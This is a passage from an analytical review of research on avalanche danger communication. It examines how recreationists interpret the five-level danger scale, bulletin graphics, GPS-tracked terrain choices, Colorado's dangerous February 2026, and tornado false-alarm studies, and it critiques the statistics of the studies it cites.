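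Readers don't have to recall the scale from memory to use a bulletin, because the number and colour appear next to the word. Poor recall may therefore be less of a problem than it looks for the simple rating, which exists largely for people without training.

A smaller test shows more directly what the words convey on their own. People of type A had to arrange the five signal words, given in random order, by severity. Of the 35 who gave complete answers, 26 got the order right. Seven of the nine mistakes involved Considerable, and five people swapped it with High. Someone who swaps them would be too cautious at level 3 and not cautious enough at level 4. The group is tiny, but the result supports the old American objection to "Considerable" and is a good reason to keep the numbers.

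### The slider question

Morgan and colleagues studied what people think the danger levels mean by asking them to place each level on a scale from 0 ("no avalanche hazard at all") to 100 (widespread large natural avalanches that reach the valley bottom). Participants used two sliders to set a minimum and a maximum for each level, and the ranges could overlap or leave gaps. The researchers discarded 446 of the 3,130 responses because people had misused the sliders or had not placed each level higher than the one before.

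They then fitted curves through the midpoints of the ranges and sorted the remaining 2,684 people into seven groups with similar answers.

| Shape of the answer | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Equal steps, narrow ranges | 46.2% |
| Equal steps, wide ranges | 15.1% |
| Steps shrink towards the top, narrow ranges | 24.7% |
| Steps shrink slightly, very wide ranges | 3.3% |
| Steps shrink, with wide ranges at the bottom | 1.9% |
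| Steps shrink, with wide ranges at the top | 1.6% |
| Steps grow towards the top | 7.2% |

The paper's abstract reports that 65% of participants see the scale as linear, but the two groups with equal steps add up to only 61.3%, and the paper does not explain the difference. The authors probably also counted the 3.3% whose steps shrink only slightly as linear, which gives 64.6%. The other three groups with shrinking steps then add up to 28.2%, which matches the 28% the paper reports for that shape. Either way, a clear majority drew roughly equal steps, and only 7.2% drew steps that grow.

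Professionals were no more likely than others to draw growing steps, and those who did draw them shared no particular background. Morgan and colleagues suggest that many recreationists have never heard that the steps grow. The official North American graphic shows five blocks of the same size, numbered 1 to 5, and Avalanche Canada's tutorial doesn't mention the growing steps, although the Utah Avalanche Center and SLF do.

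### Is a straight line a mistake?

Morgan and colleagues call the linear answers a misperception that could lead to serious misunderstandings. That may be too harsh, because an accurate answer is very hard to mark on this slider. The table below sets 5-Extreme at 100 and shows where the lower levels fall if danger rises in equal steps, doubles at each level, or quadruples at each level. Quadrupling is close to the average increase in risk per level measured from GPS tracks.

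| | Low | Moderate | Considerable | High | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal steps | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
| Doubling | 6 | 13 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
| Quadrupling | 0.4 | 1.6 | 6 | 25 | 100 |

The sliders moved in steps of 2. Someone who believed that risk quadruples from one danger level to the next would have had to put Low at 0, Moderate at 2 and Considerable just above them, leaving most of the line empty. Few people would fill in a survey that way, even if they knew the research.

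The line also has no unit, so a participant may have spaced the levels evenly as five grades of seriousness without believing that 4-High is only a third more dangerous than 3-Considerable. Earthquake magnitudes are evenly spaced in the same way, although each whole step up means about 32 times as much energy released. The ends of the line describe avalanches, not the chance of being caught in one, so the answers are about danger and can't show directly that people are wrong about risk.

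Earlier experiments, in which recreationists chose between imaginary trips, are compatible with people responding to danger as something that multiplies from one level to the next. The danger level affected their choices in a roughly linear way, which Morgan and colleagues see as support for their result. But models of such choices usually measure preferences on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps mean that each level multiplies the odds of choosing a trip by the same factor.

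The shrinking steps are harder to justify, because even reading the scale logarithmically would make the steps between levels roughly equal. One explanation is that people may have learned to tell the lower levels apart but have only a vague idea of the upper ones, which they rarely see. Between 2010 and 2019, Avalanche Canada's forecasts were at High only 6.0% of the time and at Extreme 0.1%. The slider also stops at 100, so anyone who has placed High at 80 has little room left for Extreme.

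The researchers expected the shape people drew to be related to how they said they used the danger level, but they found no obvious connection. They suggest that the differences between the shapes were too subtle to matter, or that the travel advice beside each level influences decisions more than any mental picture of the scale. They also acknowledge that the slider task was difficult and recommend trying other formats. A more direct question would be how many times more likely a skier is to trigger an avalanche at level 3 than at level 2.

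The slider result is good evidence that readers do not infer a steep rise in risk from the numbers 1 to 5 alone. This supports the argument that forecasters should state relative risk, since "about four times the risk of yesterday" would give readers information that the scale leaves out.

### What people say they do at each level

Participants also said how each level affects their decision to go out. Most (90.7%) said they stay out of the backcountry at Extreme because of the danger level alone, and 62.0% said this of both High and Extreme. For Low, 32.5% said they go out based primarily on the danger level.

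Two patterns account for about 59% of participants. In the larger one (31.3%), people rely mainly on the danger level when it is Low, turn to the avalanche problems and other details at Moderate and Considerable, and stay at home from High upwards. The second (27.9%) is the same except that people still rely mainly on the level at Moderate. Another 17.0% use the details at Considerable and High and stay at home only at Extreme, while 13.7% use the details at every level.

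About 72% of people who spend 20 days or fewer in the backcountry each winter belonged to the two patterns that rule out High, compared with 44% of those who go more often. Forecasters would hope for this difference, with less practiced people setting themselves a simple limit and more practiced people reading further before they decide.

These answers are the survey's best support for the simple rating, because they suggest that it works as a stop signal for people who need one. Morgan and colleagues attribute part of this effect to the travel advice in the North American scale, which would also support the case for giving instructions. The survey can't separate the effect of the rating from that of the advice, because the North American scale always comes with advice.

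The danger scale may not need five levels to tell people when to stop. Many of the people who depend most on the rating treat High and Extreme alike, so they effectively use a four-level scale. Morgan and colleagues discuss dropping Extreme from the public scale in North America. Considerable would then move from the middle of the scale into the upper half, and people who assume the levels are evenly spaced would take it more seriously. But avalanche services would have to rewrite their teaching materials and decision aids, and North America would no longer share a scale with Europe, where authorities need the fifth level for roads and villages.

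Most deaths occur when the danger is rated Considerable, but that rating alone does little to help readers decide what to do. Most readers say they turn to the bulletin's details at that level, so their safety depends on whether they can use that information.

### From the bulletin to the map

Many recreationists seem to overestimate their ability to apply the bulletin when choosing slopes. Morgan and colleagues cite this finding from *Examining risk literacy in a complex decision-making environment* (Finn, 2020), which used 3,198 responses from the same survey to study how well recreationists understand bulletins, given the way they use them. The survey included an exercise in choosing slopes with the help of a bulletin. Overestimating this ability matters most for people who think of themselves as type D or E. A type B reader with poor map skills can still fall back on a simple limit, but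 a type D reader with the same skills may head for a slope at 3-Considerable because she believes she has avoided the avalanche problem.

The graphic that shows where an avalanche problem is can make a bulletin easier or harder to use. Fisher, Haegeli and Mair (2021), in *Impact of information presentation on interpretability of spatial hazard information*, compared three kinds of graphic in the 2020 survey that also tested travel advice. Canadian bulletins use a compass for the aspects and a separate mountain for the elevations, which the reader has to combine. US bulletins use a rose, a compass divided into rings for the elevation bands, so one shaded cell can mean "north-facing, above the treeline". Both kinds repeat the graphic for each avalanche problem, while the third shows all the problems in one graphic.

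Each of the 3,056 participants worked with only one kind. They received a bulletin with two avalanche problems and a simplified map with three routes, and ranked the routes by exposure. The right order depended on how many combinations of aspect and elevation along each route had a problem. Everyone did this four times, twice with routes that stayed on one aspect and twice with routes that crossed several. Guessing would give the right order about one time in six.

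Participants ranked the routes correctly in 74.6% of the tasks. The next table shows the researchers' estimates of how several factors changed the chance of a correct ranking, with the other factors held constant.

| Factor | Chance of a correct ranking |
|---|---|
| Rose for each problem | 75.2% |
| Separate graphics | 72.2% |
| All problems in one graphic | 71.1% |
| Route on one aspect | 80.0% |
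| Route across several aspects | 64.3% |
| No avalanche training | 66.4% |
| Introductory course | 73.7% |
| Professional training | 76.8% |
| Passed a map-reading test | 77.1% |
| Failed it | 68.2% |

The rose did best, but its lead was small and was statistically significant only over the single graphic. It had a clearer advantage in speed, with people taking an estimated 95 seconds per task, compared with 107 seconds for the separate graphics. After the test, participants saw all three kinds and rated the rose the most effective. The researchers detected no difference in its benefit between people with and without training, so a service that switched to it would probably not help one group at the expense of the other.

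Most of the difficulty remains even with a better graphic. Going from a simple route to one that crosses several aspects lowered the chance of success by about 16 percentage points, five times the difference between the rose and the separate graphics. Real ski tours often cross several aspects. They also involve slopes of different steepness and overhead slopes that could avalanche, but the researchers left both out of the task so that it would have one right answer.

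This experiment strongly supports the case for calculating the risk of a particular route. If the map and the bulletin are right, software identifies each slope's direction and counts the affected sections correctly every time, while people, most of them trained, got about a quarter of the rankings wrong. The software may still be wrong about the snow.

### Text, symbols and pictures in Norway

Norway has published national avalanche bulletins only since 2013, so its warning service had good reason to check whether readers understood them. In *Communicating public avalanche warnings*, Engeset, Pfuhl and colleagues (2018) first had to define understanding. They asked 110 people from the service, mostly forecasters and observers, what a reader should conclude from two bulletins, one at 2-Moderate with wind slabs and the other at 4-High with wet slabs. Members of the public then chose from the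 same list of conclusions. They gained a point for each conclusion that more than a third of the experts had chosen and lost a point for each that fewer than a fifth had chosen.

The 177 people who completed this part saw one of four versions of each bulletin:

- the danger level with its standard explanation
- the avalanche problem with technical details and advice
- the avalanche problem with technical details only
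- the avalanche problem with advice only

At 2-Moderate, people who saw only the danger level and its explanation understood the bulletin clearly worse than people who saw any other version. At 4-High, that version worked as well as any other, and the version with technical details but no advice worked worst. The difference makes sense because a skier at 4-High mostly has to decide whether to go at all, and the danger level is enough for that. At 2-Moderate, she will probably go and needs to know which slopes to avoid.

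So the simple rating works well on days when the simplest decision is also the best one. On days at the lower danger levels, which are far more common, the Norwegian result favours describing the problem. Advice was most clearly useful at 4-High, where people who got technical details but no advice scored lower than those who got only the problem and advice. However, the scores measure agreement with the experts, so an unusually cautious reader could lose points for ticking extra precautions.

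Another part of the survey asked 222 people to rate how well text, symbols and pictures conveyed an avalanche problem. They preferred text and symbols to photographs, and 89% rated the new European symbols as good or OK, although Norway had only just introduced them. People with more experience liked the symbols more. A photograph shows one slope on one day, and its irrelevant details may distract from the message.

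These ratings measure what people liked, which is a poor guide to what they understood. In the test with the two bulletins, people who thought a version communicated well scored only slightly better at 2-Moderate, and at 4-High their opinion was unrelated to their score. Engeset and colleagues did not test whether the symbols or photographs led to better decisions.

In the comments, eleven people wrote that the diagram of the core zone was easy to misunderstand because they couldn't tell whether the dark sectors were the dangerous ones or the safe ones. A skier who guessed wrong would pick the slopes the forecaster wanted her to avoid. The service later changed the colour from grey to red and moved the avalanche problems higher up the page.

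### Seventeen skiers around Grenoble

French skiers were making the same mistake seven years later. *Appropriation de l'information du risque avalanche par les pratiquants de ski* (Gruet, 2025), a master's thesis linked to a project with the French weather service, Météo-France, reports interviews with 17 ski tourers between April and June 2025. Gruet asked them to think aloud while they read a real bulletin, and then to apply bulletin summaries to two tours in the Belledonne mountains. Interviews like these can show how a mistake comes about, but not how common it is.

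One woman couldn't say whether the dark side of the French compass diagram was the safe one. She also mistook it for a wind rose and concluded that the wind had blown from one side and piled snow on the other. Other skiers read the diagram easily but found it useless when every sector was black. On those days it can't help anyone choose a slope, because it doesn't show which avalanche problem affects which aspect. Gruet recommends a separate graphic for each problem, showing both aspect and elevation as the American rose does.

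Of the 17 skiers, 13 started with the danger level and the other symbols in the header, and sometimes they read nothing else. Only four said they look at the second page, which contains the snow and weather data, and another four hadn't known it existed. One skier who had used the bulletin for 15 to 20 years said he bases his assessment on the danger level and stops at the header if the level isn't too worrying, so experience alone evidently doesn't turn a type B reader into a type D.

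Five skiers could name the official avalanche problems. Nine others didn't know the categories but could describe much of what lies behind them, such as wind that piles up snow or a sudden change in temperature. The official labels added little to what they understood. Ordinary words could mislead readers. The forecaster used "good layer of fresh snow" to mean a thick layer, but three skiers said that the phrase made them, or would make anyone, want to go skiing.

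Nobody in the group thought of level 3 (Considerable) as merely average. One skier remarked that being in the middle of a scale from 1 to 5 doesn't make it medium. This doesn't fit the worry that people underrate level 3 because it is in the middle of the scale. Several went out at level 3 anyway because otherwise, as one put it, they would hardly go touring any more. Nine said they were wary of slopes steeper than 30 degrees on such days.

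Skiers who understood only part of the bulletin still made decisions, often cautious ones. Eleven allowed a wider safety margin than they thought a better-informed person would need, for example by choosing gentler slopes. Five relied on more knowledgeable companions. Eight switched to another place, day or sport. Incomplete understanding is therefore not always dangerous, provided people know it is incomplete. The woman who misread the compass diagram knew she found it difficult, unlike Finn's overconfident readers.

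The interviews partly support both advocates of a simple rating and advocates of plain instructions. Nearly everyone takes in the danger level, but the technical vocabulary further down the bulletin puts many readers off. Two skiers asked for links explaining the terms.

### How the samples affect the results

Almost all these participants volunteered, and most knew a lot about avalanches. Morgan and colleagues recruited through social media and the websites of warning services. More than four in five of their participants had some training, and only 1.3% were of type A. In the Norwegian survey, 97% said they always or regularly use the bulletins. Gruet began with ski tourers he could easily reach and asked them to recommend others, so he mostly met people from the Grenoble area. Researchers can reach more typical skiers by questioning them in the field, as the German Alpine Club has done.

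The bias skews the results in different directions. It almost certainly makes recall and map skills look better than they are, because untrained people did worse at both. Snowmobilers ranked the routes correctly about 66% of the time, compared with 78% for backcountry skiers, but made up only 5% of that sample. The share who say they stay home at High may be too low, because people with fewer days in the backcountry were more likely to say so. The bias probably affects the shapes from the slider question least, because training made little difference to them.

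Comparisons between formats are also fairly reliable, because Fisher and Engeset and their colleagues assigned the versions at random. An unusually skilled sample therefore raises the scores for every version. Such a sample could still hide the benefit of a format that helps only beginners, and the Norwegian survey in particular had few beginners.

People who find a task confusing also tend to quit before the end. In Norway, 485 people answered at least part of the survey, but only 177 finished the comprehension test. The other 308 probably include many of the readers who are hardest for forecasters to reach.

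## Do bulletins and warnings change what people do?

A bulletin can prevent an accident only if someone does something different after reading it, such as choosing a gentler slope or staying at home. Researchers find this effect much harder to study than whether readers understand the bulletin, because nobody can see what the same person would have done without it.

Comparing people who read bulletins with people who don't can't by itself show whether bulletins change behavior, because careful people are more likely to read them. If readers ski gentler slopes, they might have done so anyway.

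It is also hard to measure a bulletin's effect by comparing days with different danger levels, because weather and snow affect behaviour too. A storm that raises the danger from 2-Moderate to 3-Considerable brings fresh powder, so more skiers may head for steep slopes even if the bulletin makes each of them a little more careful. That can make the bulletin seem less effective than it is. It can seem more effective than it is when wind and poor visibility keep people at home on the worst days, or when skiers are careful because they can see half a metre of new snow for themselves.

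Most safe trips also go unrecorded, as do skiers who read the bulletin and decide not to go. Langford, Haegeli and Rupf (2020) noted that no country had a comprehensive system for monitoring who goes into the winter backcountry.

### Interviews in two Austrian car parks

*The German Alpine Club (DAV) Ski Touring Study*, by Streicher, Hummel and colleagues, came closest to following skiers from reading the bulletin to skiing the slope. In the winters of 2019/20 and 2021/22, interviewers met 112 groups (345 people) at the starting points of two popular touring areas, Namlos and Kelchsau. They questioned each group before and after its tour, and at the end asked what the day's bulletin had said.

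The researchers also needed to know how dangerous each tour was. Before the surveys began, a mountain guide mapped every place on the usual routes where an avalanche could start on a slope of at least 30 degrees or come down from above. On each survey day, experts assessed these places under the current conditions and, for each hazardous one, recommended keeping a distance, crossing one at a time, avoiding the place or ending the tour. The researchers could then compare these recommendations with what the group did.

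The table shows how many of the 86 groups in the analysis of bulletin knowledge gave correct and complete answers. The last four rows cover the hazardous spots, the kinds of places where the danger was greatest according to the bulletin.

| What the group knew | All groups (86) | At 2-Moderate (42) | At 3-Considerable (38) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger level | 90.7% | 85.7% | 97.4% |
| Avalanche problems | 63.9% | 54.8% | 73.7% |
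| Elevation | 43% | 41% | 28% |
| Aspect | 51.2% | 43% | 36% |
| Terrain form, such as gullies | 39.5% | 39% | 26% |
| Steepness | 24.4% | 26% | 14% |

Knowledge of the danger level has improved a great deal. In the Alpine Club's previous study, published in 2005, just under 66% knew the level, and in a 2014 study in northern Italy, 52.5% did. These groups were also well prepared in other ways, with an average of 16 years of ski touring experience and full avalanche equipment in 92% of cases.

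They knew much less about where the danger was. Streicher and colleagues report that 39.5% fully knew the hazardous spots, but this is the average of the last four rows. Only 24.4% knew the steepness, so at most 24.4% can have known all four details. The overall figures also don't quite match the breakdown by danger level. Even if all six groups surveyed at 1-Low had known the aspect, the overall share would be about 44%, not 51.2%. These discrepancies don't matter much, because far more knew the danger level than knew the hazardous spots.

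Knowledge of the hazardous spots was also lower at level 3, where it would be most useful. The researchers reasonably suggest that most groups consider whether the tour as a whole is possible that day, rather than planning it slope by slope, and remember one or two critical places, such as "the crossing up there". A skier who knows that it snowed with a west wind can also work out which gullies may be dangerous without memorising the bulletin's list.

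### Did the better-informed groups take less risk?

Groups that knew more about the bulletin did not behave more safely. Streicher and colleagues scored each group's knowledge and found no significant correlation between that score and how dangerous the group's tour was or how appropriately the group behaved at the hazardous places.

This result is weaker evidence than it sounds against the hope that better comprehension will prevent accidents. With about 40 groups at each of the two main danger levels, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.3 to reach statistical significance, so the study could easily have missed a modest link. All but one of the groups also said they normally use the bulletin, so the researchers were comparing people who remembered more of it with people who remembered less, and had almost nobody who ignored it.

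Streicher and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how the tours changed with the danger level. They suggest in the abstract that groups may choose safer routes when the danger is higher, but they write in the results that groups at level 3 chose tours with a higher risk potential than groups at level 2. The averages they report are practically the same, at 5.76 for level 3 and 5.71 for level 2, and so support neither statement.

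Groups may still have taken the danger level into account, even though the scores were equal. The score reflects how hazardous the places along the route were that day, and the same route has more hazardous places at level 3 than at level 2. Groups at level 3 had therefore probably picked somewhat easier tours, as the researchers say in their conclusion. That would keep the risk potential constant without lowering it.

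On the slope, groups at level 3 seemed to do slightly worse, for example by failing to spread out where they should have. Their average score for appropriate behaviour was 6.08, compared with 7.31 at level 2, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. The published p-value of 0.044 comes from a one-sided test, which tests for a change in only one direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Some of the difference may also be due to the valley, since two thirds of the groups at level 2 were in Namlos and two thirds of those at level 3 were in Kelchsau.

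The interviewers surveyed no one on days rated 4-High, and they met only people who had already decided to go. If the bulletin's main effect is to keep people at home on dangerous days, interviews at a car park will miss it.

### What GPS tracks show

GPS tracks record where people went without relying on their memory. Johnson and Hendrikx asked backcountry skiers, mostly in North America and Europe, to record their tours on a phone and fill in a short survey after each one. More than 2,000 people signed up, and 482 supplied 770 complete tracks. The table shows the average share of a tour spent on slopes of 35 to 39.9 degrees, which are steep enough for slab avalanches. It leaves out a group of only 16 people who had attended an evening talk.

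| Avalanche training | Low | Moderate | Considerable | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1% | 7.4% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Introductory course | 4.3% | 4.4% | 2.6% | 4.3% |
| Second-level course | 6.7% | 6.6% | 4.2% | 2.9% |
| Professional or guiding course | 9.6% | 4.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

Every group spent less time on these slopes at Considerable danger than at Moderate. People with a second-level course cut their share of time there from 6.6% to 4.2%, or from about 16 minutes to 10 on a four-hour tour. That adjustment is real but small compared with the change in danger. If the risk on a given slope rises about fourfold, as the Swiss data suggest, a skier who spends a third less time there still takes on roughly two and a half times the risk.

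Johnson and Hendrikx conclude that better-trained skiers adapt more, except those with only an introductory course, and they see this exception as a possible weakness in how such courses are taught. The table only partly supports their conclusion. Untrained people made the largest cut between Moderate and Considerable, although there were too few of them for the result to be statistically significant. People with an introductory course made about the same relative cut as those with a second course. They stand out only at High, when few people go touring, so a handful of unusual tours could account for the 4.3%.

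Hendrikx, Johnson and Mannberg (2022), in *Tracking decision-making of backcountry users using GPS tracks and participant surveys*, analysed the 770 tracks using a scale that sorts terrain into simple, challenging and complex. Skiers who called themselves experts spent more time in complex terrain than those who called themselves intermediate. WildSnow's *Researchers dig into GPS data and user surveys* quotes the researchers as finding that this held at every danger level except High and Extreme. Johnson told the website that most people were skiing moderate slopes in fairly safe conditions, which he took as a sign that "the system is working". The experts may hold back on the worst days, but skill at skiing doesn't stop a slab from breaking, and they still spent more time in complex terrain than the intermediates when the danger was Considerable.

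Volunteers who send in their own tracks are probably keener and better informed than most skiers. In Colorado, researchers instead approached people where they entered the backcountry and asked one person in each group to carry a small GPS unit. Miller, Squires and colleagues, in *Terrain Selection and Forecasted Avalanche Danger*, analysed 2,045 tracks recorded by skiers and snowmobilers between 2010 and 2013. They looked up the forecast danger for the elevation and aspect of every point.

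Terrain choices differed only slightly between danger levels, and people did not clearly become more cautious as the danger rose. In 44% of the tracks, people crossed slopes steeper than 27.4 degrees where the forecast was Considerable or High, but that limit includes slopes that are usually too gentle for slab avalanches. *Acceptable Risk for Backcountry Skiers and Riders from Avalanche Hazards* (Miller, Squires and colleagues, 2018) used a limit of 33.5 degrees for skiers alone, and found that 35% of 687 tracks crossed such slopes at Considerable or High. These crossings lasted a little over two minutes on average, which is long enough to trigger an avalanche.

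The Colorado data also illustrate how snow quality can hide a bulletin's effect. The average danger level was 2.29 at the places where people went, compared with 2.14 across all the days, elevations and aspects in the sample. People may have gone out more often after snowfall, or preferred the high, shady slopes where good snow and high danger often coincide, but neither would prove that they ignored the forecast.

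### One mountain in Montana

Researchers can remove some of these differences by watching a single slope. Saddle Peak is next to the Bridger Bowl ski area in Montana. Skiers can reach it by a short walk from a lift, but the ski patrol does not control avalanches there.

Sykes, Hendrikx and colleagues (2020), in *Combining GPS tracking and survey data to better understand travel behavior*, gave GPS units to 136 skiers over 19 days. They examined how far each skier went beyond the ski area boundary before descending, because those who went further spent more time in complex terrain. This distance differed significantly for women, people with avalanche training and people with particular beliefs about avalanche control on the slope. The statistical model also included the danger level, but they do not report it as a significant factor.

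*Travel behavior and decision-making biases of lift access backcountry skiers* (Sykes, 2018), the thesis behind that article, did find "subtle changes" with the danger level. On days rated Considerable, skiers travelled more on ridges and less on convex slopes, where the ground steepens below the skier. Both changes reduce the risk. But Sykes had only 20 tracks from those days, compared with 119 from days rated Moderate, so he is unlikely to have measured the size of the effect well.

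Some of the skiers could not have responded to the bulletin because they didn't know what was in it. According to the local magazine Outside Bozeman, only two in three skiers on Saddle Peak knew the day's danger level, and one in five wrongly believed that the ski patrol made the slope safe, despite a sign to the contrary at the gate.

Saly (2018), in *Using Time Lapse Photography to Document Terrain Preferences of Backcountry Skiers*, photographed the same mountain face every ten seconds and matched each skier's position to a digital map. This method can include people who would never volunteer for a study. The terrain people used on days rated Considerable differed significantly from the terrain they used on days rated Low or Moderate (p < 0.001). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but with so many recorded positions, even a very small difference can be statistically significant.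 The positions were also accurate only to within about 49 metres, too coarse to show whether someone went around a dangerous roll in the slope. Saly, Hendrikx and colleagues (2020), in *Using time lapse photography to document terrain preferences of backcountry skiers*, add that a surprising number of people skied alone, even on days rated Considerable.

In these studies, people who go out at Considerable change their terrain a little, if at all. The effect may be larger at High. Most recreationists in the North American survey said they stay at home at High, and Winkler and his colleagues found hardly any Swiss tracks at that level. Bad weather surely explains part of this, but the pattern fits the idea that the bulletin does more to keep people at home than to change where the others go.

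### Colorado's dangerous February

In February 2026, Colorado's forecasters had an unusual chance to see whether their warnings worked. After the driest start to a winter in decades, several storms loaded a weak snowpack with slabs up to 1.2 metres thick. The danger was at least Considerable every day from 11 to 28 February, and High on five of those days. People could set off avalanches from up to 300 metres away. The Colorado Avalanche Information Center issued special warnings on 11 days and spoke to the news media far more than usual.

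Avalanches caught eight people in those 18 days and killed none of them, although a skier died on 7 March. CAIC's *How Coloradans Made Decisions During February 2026's Dangerous Avalanche Cycle* draws on 357 survey responses the center collected in March, 308 of them from people who had travelled in the Colorado backcountry that month or had planned to. About 92% of the backcountry travellers said avalanche conditions had influenced their plans or choice of terrain. Among those who changed their plans, 76% chose terrain with lower danger, 72% chose slopes under 30 degrees, and 70% avoided certain aspects or elevations.

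CAIC notes that these changes closely match its advice and sees a strong connection between its messages and people's decisions. It also acknowledges that the answers are self-reported and the sample is not random. The sampling problem is serious because the center recruited people through social media, its own research panel and the mailing lists of its supporters, so the survey was unlikely to reach someone who had never heard of the warnings. People also tend to remember their decisions as more sensible than they were. The question was about avalanche conditions, so a skier who turned back because the snow cracked under her feet would have given the same answer as one who had read the forecast.

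The absence of deaths is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the warnings worked. Miller and colleagues report that Colorado averages five to seven avalanche deaths a year. If those deaths were spread evenly over a five-month season, 18 days without one would be about as likely as not. Deaths should have been more likely than usual in such dangerous snow, so the warnings may have helped, but the result could also have been luck. Even people who followed the advice on steepness were not entirely safe. On 23 February, two snowmobilers on gentle ground triggered a wide avalanche that partly buried them both.

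### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

Forecasters who issue many urgent warnings risk losing their audience if nothing seems to happen. In the road-salt experiments, slightly less cautious advice did little to improve how people responded. About three quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, meaning no tornado follows. This share varies from place to place, which allows a test outside the laboratory.

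Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, examined whether similar tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 did more harm where false alarms had been more common. Where the local share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, there were 12 to 29% more deaths and 14 to 32% more injuries. This evidence is unusually direct because it comes from casualty counts rather than what people say they would do. But Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether anyone took shelter. Places with many false alarms may also have weaker houses or tornadoes that are harder to see coming, and a statistical model can only partly correct for such differences.

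In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor and colleagues (2015) asked people how they had responded to tornado warnings. Those in counties with a higher share of false alarms were less likely to have protected themselves, which agrees with the casualty figures. But how often people thought warnings were wrong had no clear relationship with the actual share of false alarms in their county. People also had widely different ideas of what a false alarm is. If a tornado touches down 15 kilometres away, for example, residents may disagree about whether the warning was right. People might become less responsive after several wasted trips to the basement without keeping count, but the study can't show that this happened.

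Later work makes the effect look less certain. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States and found that neither the actual share of false alarms nor the number of warnings in a county predicted whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to say they would take shelter. Both this study and the casualty study could be right, since one relies on survey answers and the other on deaths. False alarms may do some harm, but probably not enough to show up reliably in studies.

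The tornado studies apply only partly to avalanche forecasting, because a danger level can't be a false alarm in the same way a tornado warning can. A day without accidents at 4-High may just mean that people stayed away. Still, the studies give forecasters little reason to lower the danger level to protect their credibility.

### An experiment that could settle the question

Research on avalanche decisions has grown quickly but has not filled this gap. *Keeping pace with human factors in avalanche decision-making* (Hetland, Myksvoll and colleagues, 2026) updated a review of 70 earlier studies with 35 published between January 2023 and May 2026. Only three of the new studies were mainly about risk communication, and the methods had hardly changed. Hetland and colleagues call for studies that can identify causes, measure behaviour and examine whole groups.

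A randomised trial could test whether bulletins change what people do. Researchers could message the bulletin each morning to a random half of the participants and leave the rest free to look it up, since hiding it from them would be unethical. They would need to recruit people who seldom read bulletins, perhaps through shops that rent touring equipment, because a reminder would hardly affect regular readers. They should also assign each group of friends to the same half, because one person who has read the bulletin can change the whole group's plans.

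With the participants' consent, their phones would automatically record every tour and every day they stayed at home. The researchers would compare everyone who was sent the message with everyone who wasn't, whether or not they opened it. Chance alone would decide who was sent the message, so the comparison wouldn't be skewed if cautious people were more likely to read it. Both groups would also have the same weather and powder.

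Suppose the message raises the share of people who read the bulletin from 40% to 70%, and the group's average share of time on steep slopes falls by 0.6 percentage points. If the message works only by getting more people to read the bulletin, the whole fall comes from the extra 30% who read it because of the message. Reading it reduced their share of time on steep slopes by an average of 0.6 ÷ 0.3, or 2 percentage points.

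Researchers could not use deaths to measure the trial's outcome. At the death rate of Swiss ski tourers, they would need more than five million days in each half of the trial to have a good chance of detecting even a halving of the risk. They could instead calculate the risk of each recorded tour with a model such as SLABS and count a day at home as zero risk.

The same trial could compare the four approaches to communicating risk. Some participants would receive only the danger level, while others would also receive travel advice, a statement of probability and uncertainty, or a rating of their planned route. The trial would be most informative on days when the forecaster knows something that skiers can't see, such as a persistent weak layer beneath settled snow on a clear day. If the people who received the message chose safer slopes on those days, the weather could not explain their choice.

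## How accurate are danger levels, and how can risk statements be checked?

A bulletin that persuades skiers to choose gentler slopes protects them only if the danger is where the forecaster expects it. A weather forecaster who predicts −5 °C can check a thermometer the next morning, but avalanche forecasters have no such instrument, because a danger level describes how easily avalanches could start, in how many places, and how large they could get. An unstable slope can stay in place all day because nobody skis it.

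Recorded avalanches can confirm a level of 4-High, because many should release naturally at that level. At lower levels, avalanches depend largely on people to trigger them, so a day without any may mean that the snow was stable or just that nobody was on the slopes. To find out which, someone would have to dig snow pits all over the region. A 2026 companion paper to the study by Müller and colleagues examined how 26 warning services used the EAWS Matrix, and concluded that a formal validation is impossible because nobody can independently measure the danger level or the factors behind it.

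### Observers, snow tests and danger signs

Researchers therefore compare danger levels with several imperfect substitutes. One is the opinion of trained observers, who rate the local danger after a day in the field. *On the correlation between a sub-level qualifier refining the danger level* (Techel, Mayer and colleagues, 2022) cites a Swiss comparison that used only cases where two observers in the same small region agreed on the level. The forecast differed from the observers' rating in 19% of those cases.

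Agreement of about four in five is the closest thing to an accuracy figure for Swiss bulletins, but it is rough. Observers see only a few slopes, and those who have read the bulletin may lean towards its level. Two observers are also more likely to agree when the situation is clear, so forecasters may do worse on the remaining days.

Snow tests depend less on opinion. In a Rutschblock test, for example, an observer loads an isolated block of snow until it fails. Observers also report danger signs, such as cracks that shoot through the snow or a "whumpf", the sound of a weak layer collapsing under someone's weight. The table shows how test results and danger signs relate to the forecast level, based on 2,201 tests and 5,996 field reports from five Swiss winters.

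| Forecast danger level | Tests with poor or very poor stability | Reports with danger signs |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Low | 7% | 4% |
| 2-Moderate | 13% | 14% |
| 3-Considerable | 26% | 37% |
| 4-High | 31% | 57% |

Both shares rise with every level, so the levels contain information about the snow. But even at 3-Considerable, about three quarters of the tests did not show poor stability. A skier who digs one pit and finds stable snow has learned little about the next slope and hasn't shown that the bulletin was wrong.

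### Different levels for the same mountains

Another way to judge danger levels is to compare them across a border. The snow seldom changes abruptly at a border, so the level shouldn't either. Techel, Ceaglio and colleagues (2018), in *Spatial consistency and bias in avalanche forecasts*, collected the levels that 23 forecasting offices in the Alps issued on 477 days between 2011 and 2015. Neighbouring regions had the same level 91% of the time if one office covered both, but only 63% of the time if two offices did. Levels drawn at random, in the proportions forecasters use, would match about 40% of the time.

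The 91% is somewhat inflated because forecasters in Switzerland, Trentino and the Aosta Valley combine small regions into larger areas and give each area one level, so many neighbouring regions match automatically. Without these three offices, agreement within an office was still 87%.

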